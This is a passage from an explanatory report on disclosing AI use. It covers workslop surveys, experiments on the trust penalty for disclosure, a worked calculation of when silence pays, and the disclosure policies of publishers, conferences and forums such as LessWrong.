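An open question records what comes to mind. Someone who wrote only "check your facts" might also want to know about the model, or might not care. If the researchers had asked everyone whether coworkers should disclose AI use, the share saying yes could have been much higher than 11.9%. The 5.0% who rejected or reversed the duty are not a measure of total opposition either. The two figures can't be compared like votes because most people who answered didn't address disclosure.

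The gap between 63.6% and 11.9% still suggests that unchecked work bothers these employees more, or at least occurs to them sooner. But the question was about work "that reaches you," so people answered as recipients. They might be less demanding when they are in a hurry to send something themselves.

All of the participants also worked for one company, which sells AI tools. About seven in ten survey respondents used AI several times a day, and software engineering was the largest profession. In a workplace where everyone assumes that colleagues use AI, people may see less reason to ask for disclosure than they would in a law firm or a hospital. Choudhuri and colleagues expect their findings to apply better to other large technology companies than to smaller or regulated organizations. They also note that they recorded what people say they expect and did not observe how those people treat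 coworkers who fall short.

### How saved effort becomes someone else's work

The 187 people who complained about passing on effort said that senders save time by not checking or shortening AI output, so recipients have to verify claims, cut padding or redo the task. One person thought it disrespectful to send a message that takes longer to understand than it took to create. Another objected to colleagues who reply to a question with a model's answer, and advised them to "assume I've already asked the AI."

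BetterUp, a company that sells workplace coaching, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab tried to measure this transfer by surveying 1,150 full-time American desk workers about workslop in August and September 2025. According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*, 40% had received workslop in the previous month, and each incident took about two hours to resolve. The Decoder reports that respondents considered 15.4% of the work content they received to be workslop. It came most often from peers, but staff also sent it to managers and managers sent it to staff.

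BetterUp put the cost of workslop at $186 per employee per month, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. The figures agree only if the $186 applies to the four in ten employees who received workslop, since for all 10,000 the total would be about $22 million a year. Fortune (2025) reports that about half of recipients saw the sender as less creative, capable or reliable, and that a third told teammates about it.

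A later survey by members of the same research team gives similar results. In *Workslop*, Liebscher, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 38% of 962 American desk workers had received workslop and lost about 3.4 hours a month to it, while 52.7% admitted to sending at least some. Recipients traced it to an average of 2.2 colleagues, or roughly one in five of the people they regularly worked with, so a minority of senders may cause much of the problem. All these hours are people's own estimates, and they depend on recipients judging correctly that a text was poor and that a model wrote it.

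In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) asked more broadly whether employees at JetBrains, a company that makes tools for programmers, had handled colleagues' material that they suspected was AI-generated, whether good or bad. Of the 299 who answered, 55% said they had, and it took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. Team leads were more likely to have handled such material than others, at 73% against 50%.

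The same survey shows how easily a company could miss the time colleagues lose this way. Technical staff who used coding agents, programs that write and change code on instruction, reported a median saving of ten hours in the past week. But the question covered only time that people saved or lost by using their own tools. An engineer could report ten hours saved while a team lead spent two hours working out what the engineer had sent.

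In *AI Workslop* (2026), the philosopher Karl de Fine Licht asks when this transfer is wrong. He describes a worker who saves thirty minutes by submitting largely unreviewed output, which a colleague then spends an hour correcting. He argues that the sender's convenience is normally a weak excuse for the colleague's burden, even when the total time spent falls. He considers workslop wrong when the burden is substantial, the sender could reasonably have prevented it, and it would not have arisen anyway. The last condition matters for the surveys because not every hour spent repairing workslop was added by AI. A worker who knows little about suppliers, for example, might have written a poor supplier report without a model too.

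He also warns recipients against concluding that the sender was lazy. Someone who tried hard but lacked the time or knowledge to see what was wrong can produce the same hollow report as someone who made no effort. Liebscher and colleagues found that people sent more workslop when their employer encouraged AI use, when they had little say over how they used it, and when they didn't feel safe raising problems at work. Their survey was taken at one time, so it can't show that these conditions caused the behavior. Still, managers set the deadlines and assign the tasks, and de Fine Licht thinks they will often bear more of the responsibility than the sender.

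### Why a "please verify" label doesn't help much

A label that reads "AI-generated, please verify" discloses that a model was used. The 14 people who complained about such labels meant that the sender's real duty is still undone, and one called this "subcontracting the work to ME."

If the twelve-page supplier report arrives with this label, the recipient learns that the sender may have checked nothing, but not which figures are doubtful, where they came from or why the sender couldn't check them. The recipient then has to check all twelve pages, often knowing less about the task than the sender does.

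Sending the same report without the label would be worse, though. Another respondent objected to polished, unverified drafts because they come without a warning that someone still needs to catch the errors. A more useful note might read, "I compared the prices with the suppliers' quotes. I couldn't judge the delivery times, so could you look at those?" The recipient then knows what remains to be done and why the sender is asking them in particular. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest attaching a short summary like this to AI-assisted work.

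It also matters whether the recipient has agreed to do the checking. De Fine Licht sees little wrong with a team that decides to treat AI drafts as starting points for shared work, provided that mistakes can't harm outsiders. Members of such a team have agreed to check the drafts, whereas a sender who just adds a "please verify" label gives recipients that job without their agreement.

### The case for disclosure

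The most common argument for disclosure is that it helps readers decide how carefully to read. Models make mistakes in fluent prose, so a reader who knows that one was used can check the details more closely or repeat a calculation. In *Reasoning transparency demands AI-use disclosure*, Fairless (2026) compares an AI-assisted document to 80 pages of sums done on a calculator that makes random errors. A reader would want to know about the calculator because, Fairless worries, many authors haven't checked every page as they are supposed to.

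This worry has some support. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, report that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. That figure includes anyone who has done so even once, so it doesn't show how often they do it.

Disclosure also keeps credit accurate. Several people at Microsoft wanted it partly so that nobody passes off a model's output as entirely their own. A similar argument came up on the EA Forum, the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. The first version of the forum's *LLM-use policy* (2026) required authors to disclose text that a model had written, though the forum has since replaced these disclosures with automatic labels. When users debated the requirement in the comments, one argued that an author who took half the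 words of an article from a research assistant would be honest only if they said so.

The same commenter's third reason doesn't depend on credit or accuracy. People who read a post with someone's name on it think they are hearing from that person, and the commenter claims "the right to know who I'm interacting with." Readers can't tell from the page whose words they are reading, even if they can judge the argument for themselves. Fairless likewise thinks people owe it to colleagues and strangers to say when they are not speaking in their own voice.

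At Microsoft, some of the 58 people in the row about relationships felt this way about personal messages. One said that the sender's attention is part of what a retirement note conveys. A model can write a warm and accurate note, but the retiring colleague will value it because they believe someone took the time to write it.

Disclosure can be in the sender's interest too. Another EA Forum commenter noted that readers who recognize a model's style, and know nothing else, tend to assume the text is spam. A non-native speaker could avoid that judgment by adding a line to say that they used a model to translate. However, experiments have found that people can also lose trust by disclosing AI use.

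### The case against

Some of the most direct objections to disclosure come from people who use AI for policy work. The World Bank's chatbot, AVA, answers questions using more than 4,000 of the Bank's reports and links its claims to the pages they came from. For *Learning from AVA*, Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 of its users and asked, among other things, whether they would disclose its help. Only a few said outright that disclosure was necessary.

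One man compared AVA to his secretary and asked whether he should tell the recipient of a letter that she wrote it if she only helped to type it. Few people would say he should. But a secretary who types what he dictates adds nothing to the content, so the comparison works best for correcting and light editing. He also said of his work with AI, "We have created it together," which he probably wouldn't say about work with a typist.

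A commenter called River made a similar point in reply to Fairless, comparing a request to disclose AI use to asking authors whether they had used Microsoft Word, Google Docs or a typewriter. River argued that the author remains responsible for every claim, whatever the tool. Fairless agreed that nobody should have to disclose using a dictionary, but answered with the comparison to the faulty calculator.

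River's objection assumes that accountability is enough. Another AVA user agreed, saying that disclosure was unnecessary once a human reviewer had "already validated and removed those risks." This is persuasive if the reviewer has done so, but AVA's users generally checked its sources only when a claim looked surprising or contained numbers. That may be sensible with a tool that cites its sources by page, but a recipient who hears that a person has validated the work may imagine more thorough checking.

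Others took positions in between. One thought authors should disclose AI help in academic writing, but in development projects he cared only whether a document worked in practice. Another would disclose help with creative writing but perhaps not with processing data. Some saw disclosure as an advantage. One thought it could lead more people to use AVA, and another expected the World Bank's reputation to make research findings more credible. Disclosing the use of a generic chatbot is unlikely to bring that credibility. All 20 interviewees were volunteers and probably more enthusiastic than the average user, and most of the researchers worked for the Bank, so the interviews are better evidence of the range of opinions than of how common each one is.

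On the EA Forum, several people argued that readers should judge a text on its merits. When a supporter of disclosure compared it to the ingredient list on packaged food, someone replied that people need the list because they can't see what is in the food, whereas they can see every word of a text. Another commenter cared only whether the ideas were good, not who typed them. He pointed out that busy senior researchers already talk through their ideas and let junior colleagues write them up.

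One of these critics thought that a rule about wording would miss the worst uses of AI. An author who restates a model's faulty reasoning in their own words would have nothing to disclose, while an author who checks every step and goes through many drafts with the model may still need a notice. This is a good objection to rules that cover only who wrote the sentences, but not to telling readers that a model did the research. It may even be a reason to tell them.

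Another reply on the forum called mandatory disclosure a form of "thought policing." The commenter argued that people may use whatever aids to thinking they like, as long as they take responsibility for what they publish, and that readers will stop listening to them if the result is garbage.

The 50 people at Microsoft who rejected or reversed the duty gave reasons more specific to the workplace. Some thought AI had become too ordinary to mention. Others thought it was unprofessional not to use AI, or to keep effective methods to oneself. A third group blamed employers who require, measure or reward AI use. One agreed that attribution was good practice but said colleagues just paste in model text, and added, "I do too, because they tell me to."

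Some companies push employees hard to use AI. Agarwal and colleagues note that Salesforce has set minimum monthly targets for spending on AI, and that an employee at Meta built a dashboard on which colleagues competed to use it the most. The dashboard came down after the press reported on it. An employee with such a target could reasonably ask why they should have to confess to following instructions. If disclosure also makes people less trusted, an employer that demands AI use but leaves disclosure to individual conscience puts honest employees at a disadvantage.

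### What changes when the sender has checked the work

Several of these arguments, most clearly the complaints about workslop, depend on whether the sender has checked and understood the work. If the supplier report is sound, concise and fit for its purpose, the recipient has nothing to repair, even if AI drafted it. The workslop surveys are therefore evidence for a duty to check, but they provide little evidence on whether someone who has checked must also disclose.

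The argument about scrutiny is also much weaker if a colleague has compared every price with a quote and can defend the recommendation, because the reader then has little reason to be more careful than with any other report. But the reader can't see the checking, so a recipient who doesn't know the sender well may still want to hear about the model, though they would learn more from hearing what the sender checked. The manager with two analysts still needs to know whether they used the same model, however careful they were.

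The argument from accountability is strong only when the sender has checked the work. A manager who signs a contract because of an invented delivery time can blame the analyst afterwards, but the company still has the wrong supplier. The advice to judge a text on its merits has the same weakness, because it leaves the reader to check what the sender didn't. It also doesn't help much with statements a reader can't test, such as the author's impression of a supplier's managers.

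Pressure from employers may excuse a person who had no time to check the work, but the recipient still needs to know what wasn't checked. That pressure is a better reason to give people time to check, and to require everyone to disclose, than to stay silent about unchecked work.

Checking a text doesn't change who wrote it, so credit and voice matter just as much afterward. How much they matter depends on what the recipient takes the text to be. Hardly anyone will care who arranged a table of prices, but a retirement note or a personal assessment of a colleague means less if a model wrote it. People also differ in how much they value hearing from a person. The EA Forum commenter who wanted to know whom he was talking to called this an "almost axiomatic difference" and doubted that argument could resolve it.

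## What does disclosure cost the person who makes it?

People who say they used AI often lose some trust or esteem, a loss called a disclosure penalty. Researchers usually measure it by showing raters work of the same quality and changing only what they tell the raters about AI use. Many of these experiments found a penalty, but some newer ones found none.

### How much trust people lose

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In every one, participants had less trust in people and organizations that disclosed AI use than in those that did not. As Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic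 designers 20% less. These figures don't show how many clients would have hired someone else.

*I Use AI at Work*, an EGADE article by the two researchers, lists other tasks, including routine emails, application letters and estimates of tax refunds. Legal analysts and hiring managers also lost trust in people who disclosed AI use.

Schilke and Reimann explain the loss of trust through legitimacy, meaning whether other people see someone's conduct as appropriate in its setting. People still expect writing and judgment to come from a human. When a professor mentions using AI to grade, students notice the departure from that expectation, and those who doubt that the professor is following the norms of the job trust the professor less. A professor who uses AI without mentioning it still appears to follow those norms.

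The loss of trust went beyond what a general distrust of algorithms would explain. It occurred whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and whether or not people already knew about the AI, according to *New article in OBHDP (May 22nd, 2025)*, the publishing journal's summary of the research.

The researchers also tried gentler notes, which said that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed its output, but trust still fell. This hurts careful senders, though a stranger can't tell how thorough such a review was. A colleague who has seen the sender catch mistakes before might react differently.

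Trust fell furthest when someone else revealed the AI use, for example after running an AI-text detector (software that estimates whether a model wrote a passage). In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann therefore suggest that disclosing AI use may still be the better policy. Whether it is depends on how likely others are to find out.

### Why AI users can seem lazy or less able

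In *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024) found that people harshly judge employees who use AI. Their explanation is that a good result normally suggests that someone worked hard or knows the subject, but if AI helped, observers can't tell how much effort or ability the result required and tend to underestimate both.

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025) reports four experiments with more than 4,400 participants in total. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes each one. In the first, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and were less willing to say which tool they had used.

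The second experiment showed that these fears were reasonable. The researchers gave 1,215 people short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, from a coworker or from no one. People rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than both other groups. Needing help doesn't fully explain these ratings, since people didn't judge employees helped by a coworker as harshly.

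In the third experiment, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did. Their pay depended on how well their choice performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while managers who used it frequently tended to prefer daily users. The last experiment compared handwritten notes with digital work such as personalized emails. The penalty disappeared when the task clearly suited AI, and AI users seemed slightly better qualified for it.

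These raters were forming a first impression of the employee. Reif told Dolan that the effect might be weaker for an employee with a long record of hard work. The researchers also revealed the AI use themselves instead of having the employees disclose it. The experiments therefore measure how people judge an employee they know uses AI, and people may judge an employee who chooses to tell them differently.

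Atlassian, a company that sells workplace software, tested disclosure more directly in spring 2026. It showed 961 American knowledge workers the same email, in which an imaginary colleague summarized a business proposal. The only difference was a short note on how the colleague had done the work. Some notes didn't mention AI, and the others disclosed that the colleague had used it, with different reasons and amounts of detail. Participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project when the note disclosed AI use.

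The company also says that participants rated the colleague "10x lazier." A ratio like this can look large when very few people called the silent colleague lazy, so the fall in recommendations is easier to interpret.

The stated reason for using AI made some difference. When the colleague said AI had saved them time, 43% of participants would recommend them. The share rose to 51% when the colleague said using AI supported the team and the client. Colleagues who gave either reason still did much worse than those who said nothing about AI.

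### What people do about a bad impression

People pay nothing to give a low rating in a survey, so low ratings may exaggerate how much they care. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), Niszczota and Grützner tested whether people would pay to punish AI users. Workers first counted emojis in five grids and earned a £1 bonus if all five counts were right. Some could look up a model's answers. Another 491 people then received 40 pence each, which they could keep or spend on destroying a worker's bonus. Each penny they spent destroyed five pence of it.

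They destroyed an average of 36% of the bonus when the worker had used the model for every grid, and less when the worker had used it less. Some people destroy money in such games for no apparent reason, so AI use may not explain all of the losses. Workers also contribute almost nothing but effort when they count emojis, so a client who needs a correct cost table has less reason to resent a shortcut than someone judging this task.

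The same experiment compared workers' own reports of their AI use with records of it. Workers who said they had not used the model lost more than workers whose records showed they hadn't, which suggests that people doubted the denials. But heavy users who reported their own use lost less than those whose use was shown by records, and admitting it may have earned them some leniency.

Fear of looking bad can also make people's work worse. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers on the job site Upwork to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. An evaluator would help decide who got more work at double the pay, and the freelancers knew the evaluator had been told to judge only how accurate they would be. For some freelancers, the evaluator could also see how often they changed an answer to match the AI's.

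Those freelancers adopted the AI's answer in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% when their reliance was private, and their accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 79.1%. Telling them that the evaluator already knew about their strong record did not help. Almog later asked returning freelancers to rate one another, with pay that depended on picking accurate workers. They marked someone down slightly more for adopting three extra AI recommendations than for one wrong answer, so the fear had some basis. The freelancers could not choose whether the evaluator saw their reliance, so the result suggests that rules that make AI use visible could lead people to use a helpful tool less.

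### Experiments that found little or no penalty

In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) asked 1,026 engineers to evaluate code that another engineer had supposedly written with or without AI. The code was the same, but they rated the engineer's competence 9% lower if they believed AI had helped. The penalty was larger for women and older workers, although Reif and her colleagues had found no difference by age or gender.

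Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, point out that the penalty in that experiment came almost entirely from engineers who had not adopted AI. It was 0.46 standard deviations among them and 0.02 among the 41% who had. Butler and colleagues then ran their own experiment at Microsoft, where 97.8% of the 447 participating engineers used AI to write code at least occasionally.

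Each engineer reviewed four pieces of code. A line in the description said whether AI had assisted with the code, and a title identified the author as junior or senior. Reviewers rated the author's competence 0.07 standard deviations lower when the line disclosed AI help, a difference too small to distinguish from chance and well below the penalty Acar and colleagues found. The same reviewers rated identical code lower when its author had a junior title, so the experiment could detect bias.

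Butler and colleagues didn't check whether each engineer had read the line about AI, so some may have missed it. Reviewers who left written feedback mentioned AI in 28 of 238 reviews of AI-labeled code and 7 of 236 reviews of code without that label. At least some had noticed the disclosure, but it couldn't have affected how the others judged its author if they overlooked it.

In one experiment, disclosure was even associated with higher trust. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) gave 69 readers with machine-learning expertise a set of research abstracts in *LLM or Human?*. A person had written some of them, a model had edited others, and a model had written the rest from the full paper. Half of the participants learned how each abstract had been produced, while the others had to guess and did no better than chance.

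Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, cite evidence that disclosure dispels suspicion. Readers rated their trust in abstracts on a scale from −2 to 2. Edited abstracts scored 0.83 among readers who knew the origin and 0.28 among those who had to guess, while human-written abstracts scored 0.78 and 0.38. Readers who had to guess looked for odd phrases and other signs of a model, whereas informed readers paid more attention to whether the abstract gave results and supported its claims.

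Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure raised trust even in abstracts that a model had written entirely, though only slightly, from 0.51 to 0.54. Since trust also rose when readers learned that a person had written the text, much of the benefit seems to come from ending the uncertainty rather than from admitting AI use. The survey also kept asking readers who had to guess whether a model was involved, which would make most people suspicious, but someone reading an ordinary report may never ask that question.

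In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) had six AI models rate 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, on a scale from 0 to 10. They changed only the AI-use statement in each paper and compared the ratings for each statement with those for a statement that the authors had used no AI.

Statements that disclosed help with writing, code or research made no significant difference to the models' ratings. When the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, with the authors reviewing each step, three of the six models gave significantly lower ratings, by up to 0.48 points. All six gave lower ratings when the statement said that AI had done all the work. Those drops ranged from 0.22 to 4.12 points, depending on the model and how the researchers asked for the rating. That statement was also the only AI disclosure that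 didn't say the authors took responsibility, which may partly explain the lower ratings.

Even a small drop in a rating can matter when a conference accepts only its top papers. Some AI models rated papers significantly lower when the agent's work was disclosed. In a simulation with one of these models as the only reviewer, disclosure led it to reject 8 to 18 percentage points more of the papers it had accepted than a repeat review without disclosure would have. Leysen and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested human reviewers in the same way.

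### What would reconcile the results

The evaluator's own use of AI explains some of the differences, but the evidence conflicts. Hiring managers who often used AI preferred candidates who did too, and engineers who had adopted AI showed almost no bias against it. But Schilke and Reimann found that neither familiarity with AI nor frequent use reduced the loss of trust. Someone who uses AI every day can still think a colleague shouldn't have used it for a particular task. In their study, only a favorable attitude toward technology or a belief that AI is accurate reduced the loss, and neither eliminated it.

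Local norms may therefore matter more than personal habits. In Atlassian's experiment, the laziness penalty almost disappeared among people who said their workplace celebrated AI use, and they rated AI users as more efficient than colleagues who didn't disclose. The Microsoft result fits this pattern, and so does the legitimacy explanation, because using AI breaks no norm in a team where everyone is expected to use it. But no study has randomly assigned people to workplaces, so those who say their team celebrates AI may simply like AI more themselves.

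The emoji experiment and the AI reviewers both suggest that the amount of AI help matters too. It can't explain everything, since Schilke and Reimann found a loss of trust even for proofreading. The purpose of the help also matters. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people criticized using AI to write code or organize schedules far less than using it for social tasks. Jim Everett, one of the researchers, says that handing social tasks to AI makes people think "you care less about the task and what it represents."

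Finally, the experiments don't all compare disclosure with the same alternative. Atlassian compared it with silence, and most of its participants probably assumed that the colleague had written the email alone. The experiments with the Microsoft engineers and the AI reviewers compared it with an explicit statement that no AI was used. If readers doubt such denials, as in the emoji experiment, they may also penalize the person who makes them, which would make the penalty for disclosure look smaller than it is. Akpinar and colleagues compared disclosure with active suspicion.

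The most realistic comparison depends on the text and the reader. A sender whose prose shows no sign of a model is choosing between disclosure and silence, and will probably lose trust by disclosing. If the prose looks as if a model wrote it, the reader may be suspicious even without disclosure. Choudhuri and colleagues found that when senders didn't say how they had handled AI output, recipients searched the work for signs of human attention and lost trust in the sender if they found none. One respondent said that after recognizing such work, "I'll be on guard for any future work from that person."

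### Why people would rather describe the process

Some people don't mind saying that they used AI, but dislike a label that leaves readers to guess how much. In Wei and colleagues' free-text survey of AI users, people who were cautiously open to disclosure generally preferred to explain how they had worked. One would mention AI "if I clarified the limited extent to which it was used." Another feared that people would otherwise assume a model had written most or all of their code.

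These fears are reasonable, because readers who assume the model did most of the work will give the sender too little credit. The sender can at least show them which parts were his or her own by writing something like "I chose the suppliers and checked the prices, and Claude drafted the summary."

Describing the process can also stop a sender from getting too much credit, which is why one respondent said they would "absolutely mention" that a model had generated almost all of a piece of work.

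There is little evidence that a fuller description removes the penalty. The note about human review didn't remove it in Schilke and Reimann's research, and Atlassian's more favorable wording recovered only part of the loss. Wei and colleagues studied what disclosers prefer rather than how readers respond, and they list comparing labels with descriptions as a question for future research.

Respondents also adjusted what they said to suit their audience. Some would tell colleagues, but not clients, that they used AI. One lecturer preferred to keep quiet about an attempt to use AI that had gone wrong, because colleagues were too enthusiastic to hear criticism. In that department, criticizing AI may be less socially acceptable than using it.

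### When silence pays

An employee who thinks only about their own reputation can compare the expected harm from disclosure and silence. Disclosure is certain to do some harm, *D*. Silence does harm *E* if someone finds out and none otherwise, so if the chance of exposure is *p*, the expected harm is *pE*. Silence is better for the employee's reputation when *pE* is less than *D*, which means *p* is less than *D*/*E*.

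Suppose that a person loses 6 units of trust by disclosing (*D*) and 10 if exposed (*E*), in invented units. Someone who stays silent then loses less on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 6/10, or 60%. At a 30% chance, they lose an average of 3 units, half as much as by disclosing. A self-interested person may therefore say nothing even though exposure can be much worse than disclosure, as Schilke and Reimann found.

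The calculation changes if readers are already suspicious. Suppose that unconfirmed suspicion does the sender 3 units of harm. Silence then does 10 units of harm if someone exposes the AI use and 3 if nobody does, for an average of 3 + 7*p*, where *p* is the chance of exposure. Silence is better than disclosure only when *p* is below about 43%.

| Chance of exposure | Cost of silence, no suspicion | Cost of silence, with suspicion | Cost of disclosure |
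|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 3.7 | 6 |
| 30% | 3.0 | 5.1 | 6 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 6.5 | 6 |
| 70% | 7.0 | 7.9 | 6 |

An employer can make silence less attractive by getting colleagues to accept AI or by raising the chance of exposure. If acceptance lowers *D* from 6 to 2, silence without suspicion is the better choice only when the chance of exposure is below 20%. Raising the chance of exposure, however, would do nothing to help people who disclose.

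This calculation covers one piece of work, but colleagues usually exchange many. If each undisclosed use has a 5% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one of 20 is exposed is about 64%. Staying silent about all 20 then has an expected loss of 6.4, slightly more than the loss from disclosure. This assumes that the sender suffers each loss only once, which may be true with a colleague who gets used to the sender's AI use, but not for a freelancer who meets a new client every week.

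*D* also differs from person to person. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a paper on freelancers, cites research in which people judged novices more harshly than established professionals when their work seemed AI-generated. Freelancers also have reason to stay silent because clients' public ratings affect whether they get more work. If women and older engineers also lose more, as Acar and colleagues found, a rule that treats everyone alike can harm some people more than others. Disclosure can also be difficult for reasons other than reputation. In research that Ahmetoglu and colleagues summarize, students who felt guiltier about using AI were less willing to report it.

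The largest omission is the effect on the recipient. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a delivery time contains a mistake that would lose the company 50, and that the manager would check it and catch the mistake if told about the model. Silence then loses the company 5 on average, before counting the time that checking takes. At a 30% chance of exposure, silence leaves the sender 3 better off. The two together lose 2, but only the sender knows there is a choice to make.

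If the sender has already checked the delivery time, the company's expected loss may be close to zero, so including it would barely change the sender's calculation. That calculation would still leave out the recipient's interest in knowing whose words they are reading and the sender's wish to be honest. Someone who thinks a colleague is entitled to the information has a reason to disclose it even when they would lose less by staying silent.

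## When should AI use be disclosed, and what should the statement say?

Most of the detailed rules for disclosing AI use come from research publishing. Publishers agree that a model can't be an author and that people are responsible for the work, but they disagree about whether disclosure should depend on the model's effect on the conclusions, its share of the wording or what a reader needs to know.

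### Disclosing what affects the conclusions

The research ethicists David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini divide AI use into three classes, which Mirończuk summarizes:

- Disclosure is *mandatory* when use is intentional and substantial. The author uses AI for a particular purpose, and what it supplies, such as evidence or an analysis, influences the study's findings or goes straight into its text.
- Disclosure is *optional* for editing, finding references, brainstorming and getting feedback on existing ideas. The right choice depends on the context.
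- Disclosure is *unnecessary* for incidental use, such as accepting a suggested phrase or using a larger system that has a model inside it.

Limiting disclosure to intentional use keeps the duty manageable. Resnik and colleagues point out that AI is now part of search engines, word processors and laboratory equipment, so authors can use it without meaning to. If they had to disclose all such use, nearly every paper would carry the same statement.

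"Substantial" is harder to apply. Disclosure is optional for editing, but a model that writes a new paragraph directly shapes the text, and a request to "make this clearer" can lead to either. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, finds the same problem in medical journals, many of which require disclosure when AI helps to revise or edit a manuscript but not when it checks grammar and spelling. Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* that the original reasons for requiring disclosure fit less well as models develop and more scientists use them.

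### What publishers require

Ahmetoglu and colleagues reviewed the policies of 11 major publishers. Authors typically don't have to disclose AI help with grammar, style or basic editing, but do have to disclose AI-generated text, code, tables, images or concepts. Publishers commonly ask for the tool's name and version, the parts of the work it affected and what it did there.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, wants authors to state whether they used AI to produce the work. Authors must also take responsibility for all AI-produced material, as *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* notes in its account of such policies. The committee gives writing assistance as an example of a use to describe, so its rule covers some help that Resnik and Hosseini would not require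 authors to disclose.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) lets authors create content with generative AI if they fully disclose its use. Its sample statement covers text, tables, graphs, code, data and citations. The ACM tells authors to disclose if they are unsure whether they need to.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a society for research on language technology, considers how new the generated text or ideas are. Its 2023 policy exempted help with wording an author's own content from disclosure. Authors who used a model to describe a well-known concept were to say where they used the description. The society also suggested that authors acknowledge a model that gave them a new research idea.

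Mohapatra and Pruthi's *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* found disclosure rules at 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences. Of those with rules, 21 referred to ACM's policy. Two other large societies, AAAI and IEEE, want authors to disclose any use of generative AI but give little guidance on when or where. ACM, AAAI and IEEE don't specify what details a statement must contain.

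### Disclosing what a reader needs to know

An international group wants to replace these differing rules with a shared "Vancouver Standard" for research articles. Weaver, Seghers and colleagues (2026) say in *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* that its backers include the International Science Council and the Committee on Publication Ethics. The group scheduled its second consultation for July to October 2026 and a third for late 2026 and early 2027, so the standard could still change.

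The draft *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026) proposes that authors disclose AI use that "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement" or otherwise substantively influences the research or its reporting. To decide, authors ask whether a reader or reviewer in their field would reasonably need to know about the AI use to understand how they did the research or to judge its reliability. Spellchecking, grammar correction, polishing and formatting generally don't require disclosure, but several minor uses can require it if together they shape the work.

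The group considered a numerical threshold but found no clear way to calculate what proportion of a result AI had influenced. It based its test on each field's expectations instead. For example, language editing may be routine in most sciences but substantive in philosophy, where the argument can depend on the exact wording.

Under the draft, authors must consider disclosing a judgment they delegated to AI even if a person later verified it. This conflicts with the view that AI use needn't be disclosed once a competent person has checked the result. The draft's position is more convincing for research than for ordinary office work, because readers of a research article assess the method as well as the result, and may want to repeat the method. A manager who receives a correct table of supplier prices rarely needs to know how a colleague compiled it.

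Like ACM, the group advises authors to disclose when in doubt. But *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* (2025), an interview study with editors of health education journals, concludes that authors need to know how much detail is enough as well as when to disclose. It urges journals to make clear that they don't intend to punish disclosure. Authors have some reason to want that assurance, because experiments have often found a disclosure penalty.

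### Labeling the words but not the research

LessWrong's rule depends mainly on who wrote the words. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* requires authors to put model output in a block that names the model, or in a collapsible section. The rule covers text that a model wrote, even if a person later revised it, and text that a person wrote and a model substantially revised. It doesn't cover light editing or code. It also doesn't cover facts, arguments or examples that a model helped to find, as long as the author writes them up in their own words.

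The moderators explained in the comments that they consider it light editing when a model changes a few scattered sentences, and heavy editing when it rewrites several sentences in a row or adds paragraphs. They allow authors to adopt a useful term from a model, but not to copy whole phrases. Authors can also have a model transcribe their dictation if the model changes little afterward.

Neel Nanda, who had objected to labeling his AI-assisted posts, suggested a tag showing how much a model had contributed to the writing. A moderator replied that a post marked "50% AI written" would barely help. People on the forum often report experiences, such as being surprised by a result, and a percentage wouldn't tell readers which of these the person really had. Marking the AI-written passages solves that problem only if readers notice the marks. Several users missed the change of font that marked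 them in the announcement, and one at first thought the announcement had broken its own rule.

The policy doesn't cover people who adopt a model's bad reasoning and restate it in their own words. A critic on the EA Forum had noticed the same gap in rules on wording. One LessWrong commenter cared much more about whether facts and arguments came from a model than about who wrote the sentences, and proposed flagging facts from a model that nobody had independently verified. Someone replied that trusting a bad answer from a model is no different from trusting a bad website, since in both cases the writer has failed to check. The commenter answered that many people overestimate models, which leads to more confident errors than before.

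A possible example from the discussion is a post about solar storms that its author researched with a model's help. One user reported that an expert considered the post's plasma physics "mostly wrong." A moderator who had defended the post then thought it had more errors than he would have liked, but he still thought that its main thesis was sound and that objections to using a model for research were misdirected. If the author wrote every sentence, the rule would not require a label, regardless of where the errors came from.

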